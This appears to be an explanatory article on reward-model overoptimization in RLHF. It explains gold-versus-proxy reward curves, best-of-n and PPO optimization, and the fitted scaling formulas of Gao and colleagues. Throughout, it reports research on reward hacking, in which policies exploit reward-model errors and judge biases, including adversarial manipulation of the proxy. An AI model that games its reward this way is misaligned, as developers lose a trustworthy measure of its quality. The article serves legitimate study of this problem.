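# Gold-versus-proxy reward curves as a measure of reward-model overoptimization

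## What are gold and proxy rewards, and how are the curves produced?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. No formula can score an answer to an arbitrary request, so developers collect human judgements of sample answers and fit a separate model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

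That number is only an estimate of what people would prefer. If training pushes it high enough, the answers often start to get worse while the number keeps going up. Researchers call this *overoptimization* and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that optimizing a proxy first improves the true objective and then harms it.

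Finding the turning point requires two scores at every stage of training. The *proxy reward* is the score that training pushes up, and the *gold reward* is the score that counts as the truth. For a real product, the truth would be people's opinions, which are slow and expensive to collect. The experiments behind the curves instead use the score from another, usually larger reward model, which the researchers define as correct. Plotting both scores against the language model's distance from its starting point gives two curves that start together and then diverge.

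### From comparisons to a reward model

The gold-and-proxy experiments borrow their setting from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained language model, on example answers written by about 40 contracted labelers. The labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to compare every pair within a ranking, so a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons. Finally, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned language model to score higher on the reward model.

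In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the *policy*. For any prompt, it defines a probability for every possible response. The fine-tuned model it starts from is called the *reference policy*.

A comparison says only which of two responses someone liked better, whereas training needs a score for each response. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) names it as the basis on which the proxy is fitted. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

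P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance of being preferred, a figure that *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering system that browses the web, reports for its own reward model. A three-point lead raises the chance to about 95%.

To build the reward model, researchers take a fine-tuned language model, remove the final layer that turns its internal state into word probabilities, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible under the formula. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss to minimize is

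−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the same S-shaped function as before. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. Only the difference between two scores enters it, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. This becomes a practical problem as soon as someone wants to draw two reward models on one graph.

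### Two ways to optimize against it

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler method. For each prompt, the reference policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. No weights change, so all the extra computation happens when the model answers. A larger n means stronger optimization against the reward model. *WebGPT* used 4, 16 or 64 samples, while the experiments on overoptimization use up to tens of thousands.

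The other method changes the policy itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this job, has the policy write responses, takes their reward-model scores, and nudges the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. It repeats this many times, keeping each step small. Usually the reward includes a penalty for straying from the reference policy, so that the quantity to maximize is

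r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for including it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training.

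### The horizontal axis

The average of that log ratio, over responses drawn from the current policy, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y from π of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policy and the reference policy are identical, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that were rare under the reference policy. Suppose the policy gives only responses from a set that made up a thousandth of the reference policy's output, and keeps their relative proportions. Each of those responses is then 1,000 times as probable as before, so the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

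When a reader of the LessWrong post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* asked why the researchers used KL as their measure, one of them replied that they had mostly followed earlier work. KL works well enough within a single optimization method because it increases steadily during PPO training and as n increases in best-of-n sampling. Whether it can be used to compare different methods is a separate and harder question.

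The plots show reward against d = √KL rather than KL itself. Near the starting point, KL grows with the square of the change in the policy, so doubling the change quadruples KL, while reward grows roughly in proportion to the change. Plotted against KL, even a steady gain in reward would appear to flatten early. Taking the square root removes that distortion, so a bend in the curve reflects how the reward behaves.

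For PPO, researchers estimate KL from sampled responses. For best-of-n they can calculate it from n alone, with a formula that Stiennon and colleagues give in a footnote:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from ranks. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single random draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n responses, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

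| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Best-of-1,000 is one nat below the 6.9 of the earlier example because the best of a thousand draws is not always in the top thousandth. The formula also assumes that no two draws are the same. A model that always gave the same answer would stay at zero nats for any n, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound.

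The table also shows that each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so the right-hand end of a best-of-n curve takes a lot of computing to produce. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) stopped at n = 12,500 because generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took around 700 hours on A100 graphics processors.

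### Why a model replaced the people

Stiennon and colleagues had already produced an overoptimization curve from human judgments in 2020. They trained several summarization policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

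That was one curve for one reward model, and researchers need many to learn how the curve changes with the size of the reward model or the amount of data. Each curve has many points, and each point needs enough labels to estimate a preference rate precisely. Estimating a rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons. The *WebGPT* contractors, who had to check answers against references, spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. At that pace, a single point would take over 400 hours and a curve of twenty points more than 8,000. Simpler tasks go faster, but the differences of interest are often small, and measuring them takes more labels.

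For its scaling experiments, the *WebGPT* team had already replaced human evaluators with a "validation" reward model trained on a separate part of the human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, removed people from the experiment altogether. A fixed gold reward model both labels the proxy's training data and scores the results. Gold scores take little compute to produce, and they reflect exactly the standard that produced the labels. A reward model may not be a suitable gold standard, and Gao and colleagues list this among the points still to validate.

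### The experiment step by step

The gold model is the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. It was trained on human rankings, but the experiment uses no human judgement after that. The prompts are the same broad mix of instructions used for InstructGPT. In most runs, the policy is a GPT-3-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations.

Gao and colleagues first had the policy generate pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both responses. The one with the higher gold score was labelled "preferred", however narrow the margin. They produced 100,000 labelled comparisons this way and held back 10% for testing. They had also tried drawing the labels at random, but stopped because the results were noisier.

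Human labels are much less consistent. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. So when Coste and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with openly available models, they ran it both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong.

Gao and colleagues then trained proxy reward models of many sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining 90,000 comparisons. They left out two even smaller models that did hardly better than chance. All the proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model. Coste and colleagues say this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture in full. They keep the same proportions in their own version, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion.

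The team then optimized against each proxy without using the gold model. In the PPO runs, they set the explicit KL penalty to zero, except in one set of runs that tested the penalty. For best-of-n, they first went up to n = 1,000 and chose a formula for the gold curve, then ran n = 60,000 to test the formula.

Last, both models scored the chosen responses at each stage. For PPO, these responses came from the policy at successive points in training. For best-of-n, the researchers used an estimator from the *WebGPT* paper that avoids generating a fresh batch for every n. They generated one large pool of responses per prompt and calculated, for each response, the chance that it would have the highest proxy score among n picked at random from the pool. Averaging the proxy and gold scores, weighted by these chances, gives both curves for every n up to the size of the pool, with less noise than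 repeated random picking.

### Putting two models on one scale

The raw scores of two reward models are not comparable. Their zero points are arbitrary, as seen from the loss function, and in this experiment their units also differ.

Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the reference policy's average is zero. Both curves therefore start at zero, and every later value is a gain or loss relative to that policy. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, so gold reward is measured in standard deviations.

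The proxy's unit needs more care because the labelling rule distorts it. If two responses have gold scores that differ by 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the higher-scoring one about a 55% chance of winning. The label simply records a win, as it would for a gap of 3. Because the labels don't show which wins were narrow, a proxy trained on them produces score differences on a scale that doesn't match the win probabilities implied by the gold scores. Without a correction, a proxy's curve could rise steeply on the graph merely because its units were small.

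The researchers addressed this by *recalibrating* the proxy. For a validation set of pairs, they computed soft labels, which record the gold model's probability for each preference (55% in the example) instead of just a win or loss. They then multiplied the proxy's scores by the constant that best fit its predicted probabilities to the soft labels. After this step, a one-point lead should mean about the same thing on either model, so it makes sense to subtract one score from the other.

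Gao and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores after the experiments were over. This cannot affect best-of-n results, because shifting scores or multiplying them by a positive constant leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n still picks the same response. They think an effect on PPO is unlikely, since the optimizer they used, Adam, is insensitive to the scale of the loss, but they allow for slight differences.

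### How to read a plot

The horizontal axis shows distance from the reference policy, either as d or as KL on a square-root scale, and the vertical axis shows reward. In the best-of-n plot that RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* reproduces from Gao and colleagues, the solid line is the gold reward and the dashed line is the proxy reward. Both start at zero. The proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises more slowly, flattens and then falls. Beyond the gold reward's peak, further optimization does harm by the gold model's standard. A developer without fresh human labels sees only the proxy reward and would have no sign that the peak had passed.

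The *proxy-gold gap* is the vertical distance between the lines, or the reward that the proxy predicts minus the reward that the policy earns. Gao and colleagues read it as a sign of how far the optimization has exploited the proxy's errors. The gap can open while both lines are still rising, in which case the policy is improving, but by less than its proxy score suggests. Overoptimization in the strict sense starts only when the gold line peaks.

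Each point on the lines is an average over many prompts, and single prompts look far messier. Gao and colleagues print one example, a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water, with the response that a proxy of 12 million parameters ranked highest at each n:

| n | Highest-ranked response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
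| 3 | a pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only go up, because a larger sample never loses its best member. The gold score jumps about. At n = 10 the procedure finds the right answer, and at n = 30 it throws that answer away for a worse one with a higher proxy score. Across many riddles and requests, swaps of this kind add up to the smooth fall of the gold line. (The gold model gives its top score in the table to the pothole, which few people would choose over the sponge.)

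These plots can mislead in two ways. Coste and colleagues put the gold score on the left-hand axis and the proxy score on the right-hand one, which makes the shapes easy to compare, but the distance between the lines no longer shows the gap between the scores. Plots for best-of-n and PPO also rarely cover the same KL range. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n curves end at 8.4 nats, while they cut off their PPO plots at 150 nats. PPO moves the policy much further for the same gain in reward, so the KL at which one method's curve peaks is little help in predicting where the other's will.

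## What shape do the curves take, and how well can they be predicted?

Gao and colleagues found that a formula with only two coefficients describes the rise and fall of the gold reward well, although each way of optimizing needs its own formula. With R for the gold reward, d = √KL as before and log for the natural logarithm, the formulas are:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

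The paper writes α and β for a and b. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies, and experimenters find them by fitting the formula to measured gold scores.

In the best-of-n formula, a is the initial slope, or the gold reward gained per unit of d at the start. The slope falls by 2b with each unit of d, so the curve is a parabola opening downwards. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the slope falls linearly with log d. It drops as much between d = 1 and d = 2 as between d = 10 and d = 20, so the curve bends sharply at first and more gently later.

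### Where the peaks lie

The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b d, which gives

d = a/2b and R = a²/4b.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1. At that distance a − b log d equals b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1) and R = b × exp(a/b − 1).

The height of this peak is therefore b times its d. The following example uses invented coefficients purely to illustrate the arithmetic:

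| | Best-of-n, a = 1, b = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, a = 1, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | about 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | about 1.79 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | about 148 nats |

A KL of 6.25 nats corresponds to n of about 1,400. To follow the parabola all the way back to zero, an experimenter would need 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n experiments can therefore show the top of such a hump and the start of the descent, but hardly more. PPO can go much further. (Since the coefficients are invented, the higher peak in the right-hand column is no evidence that reinforcement learning earns more.)

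The caption to the paper's plot of predicted best-of-n maxima contains an error that could mislead anyone using the formulas. It gives the maximum gold score as α/2β, which is the location of the peak, instead of α²/4β, which is its height. In the example, the caption's expression gives 2.5 for a peak that is 1.25 high. The version Gao and colleagues published at the 2023 ICML conference has the same caption.

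Measuring distance and reward relative to the peak removes both coefficients. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gold reward as a fraction of its maximum is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. All best-of-n curves are therefore the same parabola stretched to different widths and heights, and the reinforcement-learning curves also share one shape.

| d relative to the peak | KL relative to the peak | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
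|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 44% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Most of the gain comes early. In the best-of-n example, n = 12 uses about 1.6 nats, a quarter of the KL at the peak (n = 1,400), and already achieves three quarters of the maximum gain. The curves are also fairly flat near the peak. Stopping 20% too early or too late in d loses about 4% of the maximum gain under best-of-n and about 2% under reinforcement learning. Going to twice the peak's d loses the entire gain under best-of-n and more than a third of it under reinforcement learning.

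### How the forecasts did

A two-coefficient curve can fit a single hump without being able to predict new data. The best evidence that these formulas have predictive value comes from best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose a parabola using data up to n = 1,000, then extrapolated it and compared it with later scores up to n = 60,000. They call this a "true advance prediction" and judge the formula accurate, but they show the agreement in a plot and don't give an error figure.

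Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples multiplies n by 60 but increases d, the variable in the formula, by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. That range can still be the most important part of the curve. With the invented coefficients above, the gold reward is still rising at n = 1,000, just below its peak of 1.25, and has fallen to 1.16 by n = 60,000. Someone who stopped at 1,000 samples would have seen only the rise and would have had to predict the fall from the formula.

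The reinforcement-learning formula has had an easier test. Gao and colleagues fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part of each run and checked the resulting curve against the rest. But they add in the published version that they had chosen the formula after seeing all the data. They had also rejected other formulas partly because those extrapolated worse. The formula's good extrapolation on the same runs is therefore partly a result of this selection, and is weaker evidence of how well it would predict a new run.

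Small errors in the coefficients can also shift the estimated reinforcement-learning peak a lot, because its location depends exponentially on a/b. Suppose the true coefficients are a = 1 and b = 0.4, as in the example, but a developer estimates b as 0.35. The estimated peak is then at 41 nats instead of 20, with a gold reward of 2.24. If the developer trains to 41 nats, the policy earns 1.65. This is 27% below what the developer expected, but only 8% below the true maximum, because the curve is flat near its peak. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding roughly where to stop than for predicting the gold reward.

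### Larger reward models

One use of the formulas is to predict the rest of a curve from the early part of the same run. A more ambitious use is to predict the curve for a reward model that nobody has optimized against yet, which works only if the coefficients change regularly with the reward model's size.

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size over a thousandfold range while holding the policy and the amount of data fixed. Within that range, both coefficients, a and b, changed smoothly under best-of-n, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for all proxy sizes, and only b had to vary. For both methods, b became smaller as the proxy grew, which the researchers interpret as larger reward models being more robust.

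Equal decreases in b shift the reinforcement-learning peak by increasing amounts. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.40 to 0.35 to 0.30 moves the peak from 20 to 41 to 106 nats and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24 to 3.09. These values are again invented, but they show why a modest, regular trend in a coefficient can greatly change how far a proxy can be optimized before the gold reward starts to fall.

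The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because if b kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in proxy size, it would eventually reach zero and the formula would have no peak. The results for the largest proxies also need caution, because the largest is half the size of the gold model. In the published version, Gao and colleagues warn that the synthetic setting gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Some of the improvement among the largest proxies may therefore come from their growing resemblance to the gold model, and that part would not carry over to human judges.

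More training data improves the gold curve too, but the coefficients vary less regularly with data. The first explicit law for the amount of data came in 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a proxy of 12 million parameters. The two gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner and so peak at a smaller KL. The proxy-gold gap was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Results were similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters.

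The larger policy's gold score peaks at the same distance but gains less, so a and b are both smaller for that policy, by about the same factor. Since the gap between the proxy and gold scores hardly changed, the larger policy must also have gained less on the proxy.

After the same number of training steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less far in KL than the smaller one, although the researchers had expected it to use its steps more efficiently. They offer one possible explanation, which they did not test. If RLHF updates the initial policy much as Bayesian inference updates a prior, a larger model may simply model the human demonstrations it learned from more accurately, without being any better at exploiting the reward model.

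Two policy sizes are enough to cast doubt on a strong effect in this setting but not to establish a trend. In a forum post about the paper, Gao and colleagues call the evidence "very preliminary".

### Where the formulas fail

The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0. As d shrinks towards zero, log d goes to minus infinity, so the reward per unit of d grows without limit. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, that ratio is 1 at d = 1, 1.9 at d = 0.1 and 2.8 at d = 0.01. No real policy gains reward at an unlimited rate, and Gao and colleagues accept that the formula probably does not hold near d = 0. It is therefore unreliable for predicting the effect of very light training, though this matters little for finding the peak.

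They tried to repair the problem. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope of a at the start, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient. So would a power law,

R(d) = d(a − b d^γ),

and when they fitted it, the best values of γ were small. For small γ, d^γ is approximately 1 + γ log d, so the power law turns back into the logarithmic formula with different coefficients. With γ = 1 it is exactly the best-of-n parabola. The two laws are therefore less different than they look. They belong to one family, and the fits differ in how fast the penalty on d grows.

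A good fit also cannot show that a peak is coming, because the formulas already contain one. The parabola peaks whenever a and b are positive, and the logarithmic formula peaks whenever b is positive. Even if the data show only a slowing rise, the fitted curve will peak somewhere beyond them. Other paths are possible in principle. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that, like best-of-n, are applied only when the model generates answers. Depending on the conditions, the true reward may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The simplest case of steady improvement is a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, because best-of-n then picks the same responses as it would under the true reward.

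The parabola can produce all four paths if its coefficients may be negative. Apart from straight lines, the logarithmic formula allows only a hump or a dip, so it cannot fit a run in which the gold reward falls from the first step and keeps falling, unless it falls in a straight line. This did not matter in the experiments on the InstructGPT prompts, because the curves were humps, but it would matter for someone who applied the formula to a new reward model without looking at the data points.

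The proxy score was harder to model. The best-of-n proxy curve looks nearly straight, but it is slightly concave, so a straight line did not fit well. When the researchers used the same formulas as for the gold score, they got much smaller values of b, and the fitted curves fell below the actual proxy scores at higher KL. After an early bend, the proxy score seems to grow roughly in proportion to d. A developer can always measure the proxy score, so being unable to forecast it is a minor inconvenience in itself, but it also means that the developer can't reliably forecast the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

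All these fits come from one model family, GPT-3, with policies no larger than 6 billion parameters and mostly default PPO settings. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in the *WebGPT* setting, but the coefficients and their trends come only from the InstructGPT setting. They also caution that the laws may not hold for systems capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, which their models were not.

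### The curve is an average

The law describes the average curve and may not hold for a single prompt, as the riddle tabulated in the previous section shows. The riddle's gold score has two turning points, at n = 10 and n = 100, so it doesn't fit a parabola, which has only one. Its highest value comes at the end, where the average curve suggests it should decline.

Some of this unevenness comes from chance, because the table shows only one set of draws. Averaging over many sets would smooth the path, but the smoothed path need not be a hump with the same peak as the average. Even if every prompt followed a parabola of this kind, the coefficients a and b could differ widely between prompts, and the average would still be a parabola, with the mean a and mean b as its coefficients.

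An average curve can fit well without showing how prompts differ. For example, if two prompts have a = 1, but one has b = 0.1 and the other has b = 0.3, their average is the curve from the earlier best-of-n example, which peaks at d = 2.5. At that point, the first prompt's gold reward is 1.88 and still rising toward its peak at d = 5, while the second's has fallen to 0.63 from a peak of 0.83 at d = 1.7. A developer who stops at the average peak therefore stops too early for one kind of request and too late for the other.

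### The hump in newer models

Several groups have since found the same rise and fall with other models. Coste and colleagues saw it with Pythia, a suite of openly available language models, when they optimized against single reward models using either best-of-n or PPO. They call this a qualitative reproduction, so it supports the curve's shape more than its coefficients. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports it for PPO with OPT, another open family, using 1.3 billion parameters for the policy and the proxy and 6.7 billion for the gold model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found a rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

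In the most recent study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories. Their proxy is a language model that picks the better of two stories. The policy repeatedly writes pairs of stories and learns from the proxy's choices. The gold model is a 32-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on Reddit votes on stories. Its choices are used to give each stage of the policy an Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses as in chess.

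When the policy and the proxy each had 4 billion parameters and the proxy was trained to reason before giving its verdict, the gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. Across eight matched pairs of runs, policies trained with reasoning proxies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the last measurement, compared with 60 for policies trained with proxies that answered directly. Some runs had their highest gold rating at the last measurement, so training may have ended before they peaked.

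In one experiment, larger policies seem to have begun to overoptimize sooner, whereas Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between policy sizes. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

The two results may be compatible, because one counts training steps and the other measures KL. If the larger Qwen3 policies moved further in KL with each step, they could have peaked earlier in training but at a similar KL. In the GPT-3 experiments, however, the larger policy moved less per step. The KL records from the Qwen3 runs cannot show whether the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at a smaller KL or reached the same KL in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues smoothed some of the values before saving them and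 lack a full account of how they processed others, so they decline to use the records for a quantitative limit.

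## Why does the gold reward fall while the proxy reward rises?

The fitted formulas describe the gold reward's rise and fall but don't explain it. Ordinary measurement error is part of the explanation, because it tends to make very high proxy scores somewhat too high. On its own, such error usually just makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward. The gold reward falls only if the responses that the proxy ranks highest are worse, by the gold standard, than responses it ranks a little lower.

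### Noise explains a gap but not a fall

Suppose a response's proxy reward is its gold reward X plus an error Z that is independent of X. Z counts as noise because it varies from one response to the next regardless of quality, even though the reward model always gives the same text the same score.

Some responses with a high X + Z owe their score to quality and others to luck. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the gold reward to expect from a response with proxy score p:

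E[X | X + Z = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Here E is the average and Var is the variance. The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold reward. If X and Z have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is expected to score only 2 points above average on the gold model. If the noise has three times the variance of the gold reward, the same response is expected to score only 1 point above average on the gold model.

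The formula is exact when X and Z are independent and normally distributed. X and X + Z are then jointly normal, and the fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts X from the sum. If X is normal but Z is not, the formula still holds approximately as long as Z stays within a narrow range.

The same effect occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. Economists call this the "winner's curse", and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies it to best-of-n. The more candidates there are, the more likely the winner's proxy score is to greatly overstate its quality.

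But the fraction is always positive here, so the expected gold reward rises whenever the proxy reward does. With equal variances, raising the proxy gain from 4 to 8 raises the gold gain from 2 to 4. The gap between the two gains doubles, but the policy still improves. Since their measured gold curves fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates these assumptions or something else causes the decline.

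### Where the training data run out

The main suspected cause is extrapolation. Suppose longer answers were consistently better among the responses used to train the reward model, so it learned to score length highly. Optimization then makes answers longer until they exceed almost anything in the training data. At some point extra length stops helping, but the proxy score keeps rising.

That would only make the gold reward level off. It falls if the extra length also does damage, for example by burying the useful part of the answer. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, optimized policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which strong optimization pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's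 training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

A small example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes it possible to calculate such a fall exactly. The reference policy has just five possible responses:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
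| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about a, b and c, which make up 96% of the output. Its serious mistakes concern d and e. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages:

| n | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

At first, larger samples mostly replace a and b with c, which is a real improvement. After n = 8, they increasingly replace c with d and e. By n = 100, the average response is worse than without optimization, even though the proxy's score has more than tripled. Testing the proxy on ordinary responses would barely have shown the problem, because only one response in 25 is d or e.

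Khalaf and colleagues produced the same effect with real text. They had a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model write 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. The true reward rose with n and then fell. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a selection rule that doesn't always take the top-scoring response gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. At n = 50, best-of-n picks a response from the top 5% about 92% of the time, since the chance that all 50 samples fall outside it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

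### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves with a classification that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes its four kinds, which apply to reward models as follows:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Expected effect on the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains noise, so selection partly favours luck | Gold rises more slowly than proxy |
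| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal changes at extreme values | Gold levels off or falls |
| Causal | A feature goes along with quality but does not produce it | Much like regressional |
| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the proxy | Unknown, and the fitted laws may break down |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

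Length can also illustrate the causal kind. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting for length then produces longer answers without the information that usually comes with length. Unlike the extremal case, this failure doesn't require the relationship between length and quality to change at extreme lengths, because length never caused the quality.

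The models that Gao and colleagues tested were not capable of producing adversarial effects. Four years later, Wang and colleagues described policies that exploit the biases of the judge scoring them, which is closer to an adversarial effect.

### What the two coefficients may mean

Gao and colleagues connect this classification to the fitted formulas. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, so they treat the difference between its slope and a, the linear coefficient of the gold curve, as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute b, the coefficient that bends the gold curve down, mostly to extremal Goodhart.

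This is an interpretation that the fits don't test, because fitting the formula to any hump-shaped curve gives values for a and b, whatever caused the hump. In the comments on leogao's forum post, one reader doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly. The reply was that noise satisfying the formula's assumptions can be separated cleanly, but the rest is "a bit blurry".

A further difficulty is that the reinforcement-learning formula, d(a − b log d), has no fixed linear part. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats doesn't affect the policy or its reward, but it shifts log d by a constant, which moves part of the b term into the a term. For the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the contribution of the a term grows by about 7%. Because this contribution depends on the choice of unit, it can't directly measure noise.

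Recalibration also makes the coefficient *a* harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that best matched the gold model's preferences. If independent noise were the only error and both models used the same unit, this constant would be roughly Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), where X is the gold reward and Z is the noise. The proxy and gold rewards would then rise at about the same rate. Independent noise therefore explains a gap between raw scores better than a gap that remains after recalibration.

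### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The noise formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

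Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting or penalizing KL divergence may not help if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average. In that case, for any target average proxy reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

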